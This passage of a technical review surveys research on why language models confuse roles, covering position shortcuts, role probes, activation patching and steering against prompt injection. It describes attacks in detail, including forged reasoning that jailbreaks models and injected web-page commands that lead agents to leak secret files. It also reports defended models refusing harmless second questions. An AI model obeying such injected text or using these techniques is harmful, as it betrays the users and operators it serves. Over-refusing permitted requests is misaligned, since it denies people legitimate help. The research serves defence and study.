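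Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave special weight to the first few tokens and treated everything after them as equally authoritative, including the main instruction and the attack. In the email assistant's system prompt, a paragraph of company background placed before the ban on acting on emails could therefore weaken that ban.

They also offer two possible explanations for why models rely on these cues over role tags. Pre-trained networks already treat the first tokens of a text in a special way, whereas role tags are rare in pre-training text and the mechanisms for reading them are weaker. The training prompts were also short, so system and user text may have been too close together for models to rely on position rather than task type. The experiments are consistent with both explanations but do not test them directly.

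### Repair through position IDs

To address this, the group made the difference between roles larger in the model's input. If the last system token has position ID k, the first user token receives k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, and numbering continues normally within each message. The group then trained the model on examples with this gap, choosing d = 512 for Llama and d = 256 for Gemma based on validation loss.

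The table gives the share of attacks that Llama resisted. "Retrained markers" means that the group also trained the vectors of the special tokens around each role's name, to try to strengthen the tag itself.

| Attacks | Before fine-tuning | Initial dataset | Initial, retrained markers | Initial, position gap | Symmetric dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
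| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

On the initial dataset, the gap nearly doubled resistance to extraction but barely changed resistance to hijacking. In Gemma, resistance rose from 70% to 92% for extraction and from 37% to 50% for hijacking. Better data improved Llama's resistance to the TensorTrust attacks more than the gap did.

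The gap was more useful against the second shortcut. When the researchers combined it with the symmetric dataset and placed more and more general remarks before the main instruction, both models resisted attacks better than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on examples with such remarks inserted at random also helped. Wang and colleagues prefer the gap because new examples only remove shortcuts that someone has already found. The gap lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary password requests only slightly, from 98% to between 96% and 97%.

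Another advantage of using position IDs to signal role is that the software running the model assigns them, so an attacker who controls only the words of an email can't change where the gap falls. But the experiments covered just two roles, with system text first. In an agent's session, user messages and tool results alternate, and a single gap would not separate them.

### Shortcuts in defences against injection

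Li and colleagues found a position shortcut that works in the opposite direction. They studied two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model on examples of injection. The attack typically comes late in the prompt in the training data for such defences. They gave Llama 3 and Mistral two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. With general-knowledge questions, the StruQ version of Llama refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones, while the undefended model refused 4% of second questions. SecAlign had a similar effect on Mistral, which refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones.

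No prompt in this experiment contained an attack, so the refusals can't be correct detections. A defence like this may still block most injections on a benchmark where the injection always comes last, but it would wrongly refuse requests from an employee who asks the email assistant two questions at once.

The evidence on trigger words is more mixed. Li and colleagues inserted words common in attacks into harmless prompts. LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens text before the model reads it, flagged 58.5% of these prompts, compared with 9.1% of ordinary ones. The models fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign refused at most 16% of the altered prompts, and one refused none.

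### Sentence structure as a cue

Such correlations also arise outside role training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies links between the subject of a question and its grammatical form. It defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries usually share one template in training, a model may treat the template as a sign that the answer is a country.

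To control this correlation, the group built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its genre. Each kind of fact had its own template, whose wording said only that two things were associated, so it gave no hint of the subject. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, and tested each in five conditions. The examples below illustrate the conditions with a simpler question, and the scores are for the 7-billion-parameter version.

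| Condition | Illustration | Accuracy with the usual template | Accuracy with another subject's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase, new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

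Replacing key words with their antonyms hardly affected the answers as long as the structure stayed the same. Moving a fact into another subject's template cut accuracy by about 40 to 50 points, even with wording the model had seen in training. A model that had only memorised which names go together would have done equally well with either template. The problem persisted even in the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters.

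However, accuracy was low in all three models when the template contained random words, so structure alone was not enough. A reply of "France" to the nonsense question about Paris is an exception.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them. When the template changed in a task of classifying messages as positive or negative, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B. This evidence is weaker because the researchers sorted the templates by whether the model had already answered correctly with them, which would by itself produce part of the gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset, and they tested no reasoning models.

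None of these experiments involved roles or injections, but they are relevant because a model that has learned to associate form with subject could also associate the form of an injected command with authority. Ye and colleagues argue that models do infer roles from writing style.

System prompts can also influence a model through features other than their instructions. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched automatically for system prompts that contain no task-related vocabulary but still change the results. With one such prompt, Qwen3.5-27B solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83% for the best of seven standard prompting methods. Other prompts made models favour the first answer on multiple-choice tests. Llama-3.2-1B chose it 82% of the time with such a prompt, compared with 35% when the researchers simply told it to. These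 prompts used themes of being first, so they were somewhat related to the goal, and strings of gibberish usually had a weaker effect. Most of the prompts worked poorly on other models or tests. The results also provide little evidence about how a model resolves a conflict between two roles.

### A formal account of instruction tuning

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal View of Instruction Tuning*, had earlier described this kind of failure with a structural causal model. In their graph, a text X and its target Y both arise from hidden factors L₁, …, Lₙ, such as syntax or emotional tone. The properties D of a dataset influence the factors. All of the factors shape the text, but only some of them shape the target for a given task:

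Lᵢ ~ p(lᵢ | d)

X = f(L₁, …, Lₙ) + noise

Y = g(the factors the task requires) + noise

If a dataset of reviews comes from pizza enthusiasts, mentions of food will correlate with positive judgements through the back-door path food ← D → tone → Y. A model that predicts from the whole text will use both food and tone, so its predictions will become less accurate when the reviewers change.

The proposed solution is to recover the factors separately and predict only from the relevant ones. Chen and colleagues prove when this is possible. Let a(k, i) be 1 if factor i affects the target of task k and 0 if it does not. With m tasks, the factors can be separated if and only if, for every pair i ≠ j,

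(1/m) Σ [a(k, i) a(k, j) + (1 − a(k, i))(1 − a(k, j))] < 1, with the sum running over the tasks k.

The left side is the share of tasks that depend on both factors or on neither. If it equals 1, no task depends on only one factor, so the tasks can't be used to tell the two apart.

The graph has no variable for roles or system prompts, but we can add a passage's source and its closeness to the start as factors. If the right way to treat a passage always depends on its source and never on its closeness to the start, the share is 0 and the condition holds, but the theorem's assumptions are still a problem.

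First, the factors must be independent of each other within each dataset, but source and position are perfectly correlated in role training with a fixed layout. Second, the datasets must differ enough in their properties, but order doesn't vary in a collection where the system message always comes first. Third, the functions that produce texts and targets must be invertible, so that different factors never give the same result. This fails for the source because outsiders can imitate an operator's wording. Adding the tag to X would solve this, provided the attacker can't forge it. The assumption looks doubtful for targets even in ordinary tasks, because many different reviews share the label "positive". The remaining assumptions, about the noise and the form of the distributions, hold for common continuous distributions.

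Chen and colleagues built a training method on this theory and tested it with BART-large, a small model by current standards. The method beat ordinary instruction tuning on all nine datasets whose training portions the model had seen. On an unseen test of logical inference, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 62.1%, but fell to 52.4% when the researchers removed the part of the training objective that enforces the condition. The method made no difference on three other unseen datasets. The gains suggest that the method is useful, but not that it recovered the true factors, which nobody can observe.

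### Evidence from current models

Wang and colleagues showed that a shortcut is enough to make a model fail. Changing only the position IDs weakened the effect of the system prompt's instruction. But their models had 8 and 9 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, while developers of frontier models use far more varied data.

*IH-Challenge*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, lists shortcut learning among the difficulties of training an instruction hierarchy. Its main example is a model that refuses whenever a password comes up. The researchers varied the training tasks and included harmless requests that look forbidden, counting refusals of these as failures. After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On a separate test for excessive refusal, its score fell from 91% to 90%.

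This improvement does not show that the model now uses the role tag, because Guo and colleagues placed adversarial instructions only in the lower-ranking roles. A model could still do well partly by recognising attacks, the ambiguity Wang and colleagues pointed out. The score stayed at 86% where system and developer messages conflicted.

Direct evidence also shows that released models use the tag to some degree. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) held the text fixed and found that the special role token itself carried much of the authority in three of four families of open models, and that instruction tuning strengthened this effect. The tag and the shortcuts can therefore affect the same output, and their relative influence may differ between models. Anyone with access to a model can swap the contents of two roles and compare the outputs, but shifting position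 IDs requires control of the software that runs the model, which outside researchers lack for most frontier models.

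## Does the model mistake injected text for a trusted speaker?

Ye and colleagues argue that shortcuts learned in training change how a model represents the source of a passage, which a change in output alone does not show. According to their role-confusion hypothesis, models infer a passage's role from cues that anyone can forge, such as writing style, word choice or a statement of who is speaking. These cues outweigh the role tag, so untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

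This question involves two claims. The first, about representation, is that style and tags change the same internal feature, and that style changes it more. The second, about causation, is that this feature affects whether the model obeys. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues trained probes to measure how a model represents roles. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for these probes because style varies with the tag. Text in user tags tends to consist of questions, and text in reasoning tags reads like analysis. A probe trained on such data could succeed by detecting style alone, so if it later responded to style, we would learn nothing about tags.

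To break the correlation between wording and role, the researchers took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from large collections of web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Every passage appeared once under each role, so its wording could not help the probe. Some models place their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, which puts the final answer later in the text, so the researchers also inserted random filler to keep positions comparable.

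They ran the model on these sequences and collected the internal state h of each token, leaving out the tags themselves. At each layer they then fitted a logistic regression:

P(r | h) = exp(w(r)·h + b(r)) / Σ exp(w(k)·h + b(k)), with the sum running over all roles k.

Here w(r) is a direction in the model's internal space and b(r) is a constant. The token's CoTness is the probability of the reasoning role, named after "chain of thought", the usual term for a model's written reasoning. Userness, Toolness and the other scores are defined the same way. A high CoTness means that the token's state resembles the states that reasoning tags produce in neutral text.

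The researchers only used probes that classified new web text accurately and also recognised the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. The second requirement screens out probes that only work on artificial data. But in real conversations the tag and the writing style usually indicate the same role, so this requirement may also favour probes that respond to both.

The method works better on some models than others. In an accompanying write-up, Ye and colleagues report that all the models they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer separated out reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b separated out reasoning especially well, and most of the detailed results come from it.

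### Style against tags

The first experiment used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The researchers gave the model the same words with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything tagged as user text. The table shows how each kind of text scored on the probe for its original role.

| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
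| The model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The assistant's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning had a Userness of only 2% even inside user tags. The probe had learned from tags alone, so the way the reasoning was written must affect the model's internal state in the same way as a reasoning tag. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single feature for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning", or at least two features that a linear probe cannot tell apart.

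They then sampled 200 real conversations and tested four open models. When they put user-style text inside tool tags, as in the email example, its Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never reached 20%. The tags had some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, Userness fell from 99.7% with the correct tag to 87.6% with the tool tag. A passage's position strongly affected its Systemness, which fits the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

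These results seem to conflict with the evidence from Zhan and colleagues that the role token itself often carries much of the authority, but both findings could be right. The probes read only the tokens between the tags, while the model can also attend directly to the tag token when it chooses its next action. A tag could then influence the action while barely changing how the model represents the enclosed words.

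### Forged reasoning

Models rely on their own reasoning when they answer. If style determines the role a model assigns to text, the model should place unusual trust in text that sounds like its own reasoning. To test this, the group had another language model write passages that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was acceptable. They inserted these passages into user messages or web pages. Most of the tests were jailbreaks without a conflicting system prompt, but they also bear on whether the model mistakes the source of a text.

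On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models from 2025 complied at most 4% of the time without the forged reasoning and about 60% of the time with it. The GPT-5 models complied less often with the forged reasoning, between 17% and 52% of the time. In a second test, a web page contained an injected command for an agent to leak a file of secrets. The attack succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time with forged reasoning. Without it, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on the other models.

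According to the later write-up, leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, apparently because they have learned to reject reasoning that does not sound like their own, which would mean they still judge text by its style.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the logic of the forged passages mattered by replacing plausible justifications with absurd ones based on irrelevant facts, such as the time of day. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument does not explain why the attack works. The researchers infer that the model treats the passage as a conclusion it has already reached, but the result would be the same if text styled like reasoning increased compliance in some other way.

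In a test of style, they kept each argument and had a language model rewrite it in ordinary prose. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also changed individual features of the style:

| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| One typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
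| Clipped syntax turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The two columns decrease together almost perfectly. The exact success rates are less certain. The paper attributes them to gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last match the averages for all six models, and elsewhere the paper reports success rates above 80% for the gpt-oss models.

### Ordinary injected commands

Attacks that imitate reasoning are unusual, and ordinary injected commands have no comparable "user style" that researchers could remove. So the group kept one command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates they had written. Some templates identified the speaker or used another model's chat format, while others gave no hint of a role. The agent, again gpt-oss-20b, had to summarise a web page containing the command.

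The researchers measured Userness only on the words of the command, so differences in the score had to come from the surrounding text. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

Templates that name the user might simply be better attacks for some unrelated reason. To check, the group fitted a regression that includes the declared role:

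log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

Among templates that declare the same role, raising Userness by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.601), or about 1.8. The score therefore helps predict success beyond what the declared role alone predicts.

In a smaller experiment that applies more directly to the system prompt, the group collected 160 prompts in which the system prompt and the user's message gave conflicting instructions. Before gpt-oss-20b answered, they used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which instruction it would follow. The prediction had an AUC of 0.74, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. Predicting from prompt length gave an AUC of only 0.59.

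*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the role probes to compare injected prompts with harmless ones in two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Systemness separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.80 in Gemma. For failed attacks, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.76, so in Gemma the score detected successful attacks only slightly better than failed ones. Measuring how far attention shifts away from the trusted task worked better on successful attacks in both models.

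### Two causal graphs for the same results

All of these results show that forgeable cues affect the model's role scores and its behaviour. They do not show that the role representation causes the behaviour. Let F be the form of the injected text, including its style and any declaration of who is speaking. As before, let M be the internal state that represents whose command the model is reading, and Y whether the model obeys. The role-confusion hypothesis is

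F → M → Y.

In the rival account, form affects M and Y separately:

M ← F → Y.

The arrow from F to Y stands for other internal states through which a text's form could encourage compliance. If the form acts only through those states, M is a by-product, and correcting it would not stop the attack.

Rewriting a passage in plain prose sets F from outside, so the fall from 61% to 10% is a causal effect of the rewriting. Both graphs predict this fall and the correlation between role scores and success. Changing M while leaving every word in place would change the success rate only under the first graph. M may also carry just part of the effect, with other states carrying the rest.

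The probe's score is only a measurement of M, so editing along the probe's direction will change the score but may not change what later layers use to choose an action.

### A replication with an unclear result

In June 2026, Mogford, a professional red-teamer who attacks systems to test them, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. He found the same pattern of results, though the magnitudes sometimes differed. He then asked whether the probe was reading a "lever", which affects the model's behavior, or a "thermometer", which only reflects it.

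He first steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction, using 16 harmful questions with forged reasoning in both its original and rewritten styles. This changed CoTness but had little effect on compliance. When both styles had a CoTness of about 0.93, the original style succeeded 75% of the time and the rewritten style 25%. This seemed to support the view that CoTness is an indicator of compliance rather than a cause.

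But a null result is informative only if the method could have detected an effect. As a positive control, Mogford built a direction from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should change compliance if any direction does. Steering refused attacks towards compliance lowered the success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering successful ones towards refusal lowered it from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, these are changes of one and two cases. Since even this direction barely worked, he withdrew his conclusion.

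Next he tried activation patching, replacing the forged passage's internal states at three layers with those from its rewritten version. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much, so the result doesn't show that the role representation caused the drop. An attack that depends on a particular internal state can fail when almost anything disturbs that state. An edit that made a failing attack succeed would be stronger evidence, because it would be harder to explain as the effect of general damage.

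Mogford makes two further observations that somewhat favour the thermometer interpretation. First, about 95% of the difference in internal states between the two styles lay outside the directions used by the probe. This is weak evidence because a small component of a state can have a large effect. Second, CoTness no longer predicted success when he compared only passages of the same style. This is a more serious problem for the results on forged reasoning, though the sample was small.

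### Can the templates settle the question?

Charles Ye, the paper's first author, replied in the comments under the name charlescye. He agreed that the probe directions are "downstream measurements" of the internal role feature and not the feature itself. His group had also tried steering, but the promising early results were not robust. He explained that the paper's causal claim is about role confusion and does not require the probe's direction to be the cause.

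He defended this claim with instrumental variables, a method economists use when they cannot set a cause directly. They look for an instrument, which is something that changes the cause and affects the outcome in no other way. In the web-page experiment, the instrument is the template. Let Z be 1 for a template that names the user and 0 for one that names a tool. If the effect of M on Y is linear, it equals

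(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[M | Z = 1] − E[M | Z = 0]).

The numerator is the template's effect on compliance and the denominator is its effect on the role representation. The researchers assigned templates at random, so no other variable influenced which template a trial received. The formula also requires that the template affect compliance only through M, which does not hold in the second graph. Researchers cannot test this requirement with a single instrument, so they need to justify it separately.

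Ye argued by elimination that Userness causes compliance. Compliance cannot cause Userness, because the researchers measure Userness before the model writes anything. A hidden common cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false declarations of role, and influence compliance. Ye said that anything that did all three would be role identity or a component of it.

This makes the rival account less plausible, but it assumes that one internal variable accounts for the whole effect. A template's wording might raise Userness while its formatting separately increases compliance by making the command stand out from the article, regardless of who seems to be speaking. Ye accepted that the evidence from forged reasoning is weaker still, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

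### Steering towards "user"

A direct test came from participants in the July 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a programme that the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative hosts. They returned to the web-page experiment with gpt-oss-20b and used a direction that did not come from the probe. They placed the same command after a declaration that it came from the user and after a declaration that it came from a tool, collected the states of the command's tokens at layer 11, and subtracted the averages:

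v = mean of h after the user declaration − mean of h after the tool declaration.

They then added multiples of v to the states of a command that followed a tool declaration, without changing the text. As the strength of the edit increased, the attack success rate rose from near zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting v from a command that followed a user declaration lowered the rate to near zero. A probe at layer 14 confirmed that these edits moved Userness in the expected direction. At each strength, they ran 50 trials with v and 20 with a random vector as a control. Adding v raised the success rate more than adding the random vector did.

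With 50 trials, a rate of 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise. The increase is also better evidence than the decrease, because damage to the model's processing could stop an attack but would be unlikely to produce a sequence of correct steps towards leaking a file. The text stayed the same, so something in the internal state that v changes must affect compliance. If v isolates M, this rules out the second graph for this setting.

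The experiment does not contradict Mogford's, because he steered towards reasoning in jailbreaks, along the probe's own direction, whereas the CAMBRIA group steered towards the user in an agent task. Their vector came from role declarations, so the experiment does not show whether writing style, the main factor in the original hypothesis, works through the same internal state. They also tested only one model on one task.

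It is also uncertain whether v represents the source of the command. Commands declared as coming from the user usually succeeded, and those declared as coming from a tool usually failed. The difference between the model's internal states in the two cases therefore includes anything that separates obeyed commands from ignored ones. *Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between system and user instructions, found that its steering vectors increased instruction-following whichever role the instruction came from. The CAMBRIA vector might similarly represent "carry this out" rather than "the user wrote this". Asking the steered model who wrote the command could separate these readings, because only a vector for the source should change the answer. Yu and colleagues came closer to isolating the source by patching states along a role direction at different layers.

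### A second model with a different result

In two models, *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared the role direction, which separates user text from tool text, with the behavioural direction, which separates injected commands that the model followed from those it resisted. In gpt-oss-20b, the two directions overlapped substantially, and steering along the role direction alone changed the attack success rate. This agrees with the CAMBRIA result.

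In Qwen3-30B, steering along the behavioural direction had an effect, but steering along the role direction at a matched strength did not. The behavioural result is a positive control, which Mogford lacked, so the null result for the role direction is stronger evidence than his. Userness also did not predict which attacks succeeded in that model.

Even in gpt-oss-20b, the injected commands did not look like user text in absolute terms. In 96% of samples, they scored as more tool-like than the legitimate data beside them. Successful attacks still had higher Userness than blocked ones, so relative differences in Userness may matter more than whether a command scores as user text overall. Ye and colleagues, who used different attacks and documents, found that injected commands accompanied by forged reasoning averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness.

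Qwen3-30B was also one of the four models in which Ye and colleagues found that user-style text kept a high Userness inside tool tags. The two findings are compatible if the model represents the text's source incorrectly but its compliance depends on something else.

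## Where inside the network does an injected instruction take effect?

An injected command enters the network at its own token positions, but the model computes its next action from the vector at the pre-action token, the last token of its input. Some layers must therefore carry the command's influence from its own positions to the pre-action token. Knowing which layers do this would help explain cases such as Qwen3-30B, where the representation of the source seems not to affect compliance. Researchers look for these layers mainly with activation patching.

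### How activation patching works

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. The donor run supplies an internal state, and the recipient run receives it. Suppose the email assistant forwards the inbox in the donor run and writes a summary in the recipient run. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the donor input and save the vector at layer ℓ and token position t.
2. Start the recipient run and, at layer ℓ, replace the vector at position t with the saved one.
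3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, with the recipient's text and the model's weights unchanged.
4. Compare the output with that of an unpatched recipient run.

In causal terms, the experimenter sets a mediator to the value it would have had under a different input, so the result is a natural indirect effect through one vector. Let F be a score computed from the output, a the recipient's state and a + δ the donor's. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect as

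Δ = F(a + δ) − F(a).

When the model chooses between two tools, F can be the donor's margin, the logit of the donor's tool minus the logit of the recipient's tool. The patch flips the choice if it turns this margin from negative to positive.

For patches at the pre-action token, the informative result is the layer at which the effect begins, because the results at either end of the network are largely predictable. A patch after the last layer must produce the first token of the donor's answer, because the model computes the logits from the patched vector alone. A patch in an early layer usually does little, because later layers can still read the recipient's request from the earlier tokens, which the patch leaves unchanged.

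### Exchanging one component of a state

A whole vector carries everything that differs between the two runs at that position. To change less, Yu and colleagues patched only the part of the vector that lies along a role direction d. They took prompts in which a command was either an instruction or data, subtracted the average state for data from the average state for instructions, and scaled the result to length one. The matrix P = ddᵀ extracts the part of any vector that lies along d. If h is the recipient's state and hD the donor's, the two patches are

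role patch: h′ = h + P(hD − h)

complement patch: h′ = h + (I − P)(hD − h)

where I is the identity matrix. The role patch gives the recipient the donor's coordinate along d and keeps everything else. The complement patch keeps the recipient's coordinate along d and exchanges everything else.

Suppose the states had only two dimensions, with d = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and hD = (7, 1). The difference hD − h is (5, 0), and its coordinate along d is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The part along d is 3d = (1.8, 2.4), and the complement is (3.2, −2.4). Suppose also that the later layers compute the donor's margin as 4 × (role coordinate) + 0.5 × (other coordinate) − 12.

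| State | Vector | Role coordinate | Other coordinate | Donor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Donor | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| After the role patch | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| After the complement patch | (5.2, −1.4) | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

The role patch produces a shift of 12 and flips the choice, while the complement patch produces a shift of 2 and does not flip it. The two shifts add up to the full shift of 14, as they always do when the later computation is linear.

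### Reading the role and changing the tool choice

Yu and colleagues first checked that a probe could read the role from the pre-action token. They built 1,440 prompts for each of two models by combining 60 commands with six families of phrasing, two roles, and the presence or absence of quotation marks. In the strictest test, they paired quotation marks with one role in the training prompts and with the other role in the test prompts, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probes reached an AUC of 0.924 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508.

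A separate, easier test suggests that this information appears early. Probes that were tested only on new prompt templates reached perfect accuracy by layer 4 in both Qwen, which has 28 layers, and Llama, which has 32.

For the patching experiment, the group wrote 100 pairs of user requests, with one request in each pair needing a weather tool ("Show me the weather in Reykjavik now") and the other a calculator ("Could you compute 24 plus 76?"). The model had to name the tool but did not run it. The table shows how far patches at the pre-action token of Qwen-2.5-7B shifted the donor's margin, and how often they changed the model's choice of tool.

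| Layer | Shift, whole state | Shift, role patch | Shift, complement | Flips, role patch | Flips, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 34.42 | 28.51 | 5.23 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 41.05 | 33.26 | 6.81 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 47.11 | 38.64 | 7.52 | 98% | 7% |

The patches have almost no effect at layer 16 but a very large one by layer 18. From layer 18 on, the role patch produces about four fifths of the full shift. The two partial shifts add up to nearly the full shift, so the later layers respond almost linearly to these changes.

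Llama shows a similar jump for whole-state patches, with the shift rising from 2.3 at layer 14 to 14.3 at layer 16. In the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a whole-state patch at layer 18 shifted the margin by 25.5, while a patch along a random direction shifted it by about −0.9 and patches at other token positions shifted it by less than 0.2. The late effect therefore depends on the patch's content and token position.

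Yu and colleagues conclude that the role is readable in earlier layers than those where it becomes "actionable". A probe can decode the role in layers where exchanging it does not yet change the model's choice. The model may encode the role in these layers but not yet use it, or later layers may overwrite an early patch with information from the unpatched tokens.

The choice of pairs makes the role patch hard to interpret. Both requests came from the user and the model was supposed to carry out both, so donor and recipient differed in the tool they needed but not in their role. Exchanging their coordinates along d changed almost every choice in the late layers. If d represented role alone, those coordinates would be nearly the same and the exchange would change little, so d apparently also carries something that differs between a weather request and a calculation.

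Because d is estimated at the pre-action token, it could capture the model's upcoming action as well as the difference in authority. In the prompts used to estimate d, the model is about to carry out the command when it is an instruction, and to do something else with it, such as summarising, when it is data. Yu and colleagues say that the test measures sensitivity along the direction and does not compare two roles.

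### Swapping hijacked and resisted agent runs

The tool-choice experiment contained no attacks, so the group used AgentDojo to study them. In this benchmark, agents complete tasks with tools, and some of the tool results contain injected instructions. The group paired runs from the benchmark's Slack suite that had the same legitimate task and the same frame around the tool output. In each pair, the agent obeyed the injection in one run and resisted it in the other.

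At layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the pre-action state of resisted runs with that of hijacked runs raised the attack success rate to 65.4%. The reverse swap lowered the rate among hijacked runs to 15.2%. Three controls in resisted runs, using a random direction, a random state from the same layer and a patch at another position, produced rates of 5.6% to 7.5%. As in the CAMBRIA experiment, the increase is stronger evidence than the decrease, because general damage to the model is unlikely to make an attack succeed.

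These swaps moved the whole vector, which could include a choice of function the model had already computed, as well as any information about the source. They show that the state at this position strongly affects whether the attack succeeds, but not that the model's representation of the source is responsible.

The effect of the swap weakened at layer 24, perhaps because a function call consists of many tokens. The patch affects the first token directly, but it can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above the patch, and few of those layers remain after layer 24.

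### Edits without a donor

Yu and colleagues then tested edits that need no second run. They estimated a new direction d for each suite by subtracting the average state in resisted training runs from the average in hijacked ones. The edit is

h ← h − λ · max(0, h·d − μ) · d,

where μ is the average of h·d on harmless prompts and λ is the strength. States at or below the harmless average stay as they are. With λ = 32, the value used in the larger AgentDojo tests, a state one unit above the average ends up 31 units below it, so the edit is much stronger than a return to normal.

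To compare positions, the group repeated 96 runs with the edit in different places. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Place of the edit | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Pre-action token | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

In Qwen, the edit at the pre-action token prevented 51 successful attacks and caused no new ones. Performance on harmless tasks stayed at about 95% in both models, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the result. The edit also worked when applied to the injected text, so the model must still be using the states of those tokens at layer 20. This fits the CAMBRIA experiment, which changed the outcome by editing the command's tokens at layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b. The depth at which an edit works can depend on which tokens it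 changes.

The choice of direction mattered even more. On 240 new Slack runs for each model, the group compared the earlier role direction with the direction from hijacked and resisted runs:

| Direction | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Role direction | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Random direction | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Hijacked minus resisted, from Slack | 21.2% | 19.5% |

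The random direction is a weaker control than it looks because its edits will usually be smaller. The size of an edit depends on how far a state lies above the harmless average along the chosen direction, and attacked runs will usually exceed that average by less along a random direction than along d.

The role direction redirected nearly all tool choices in the controlled test and lowered the success rate of a set of synthetic attacks from 46% to 26%, but it had almost no effect on Slack. The model may represent the source differently in these longer runs, so a direction from short prompts no longer fits. Compliance may instead depend mainly on other states, as Russinovich's result for Qwen3-30B suggests. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that one general role direction controls whether an agent obeys.

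### Longer runs and other channels

Editing only the pre-action token works less well at later layers when the run is long. In the 96 Qwen runs, the attack success rate after such an edit was as follows:

| Stage of the run | Edit at layer 20 | Edit at layer 24 | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40 |
| Second step | 33.3% | 41.7% | 12 |
| Third step or later | 38.6% | 84.1% | 44 |

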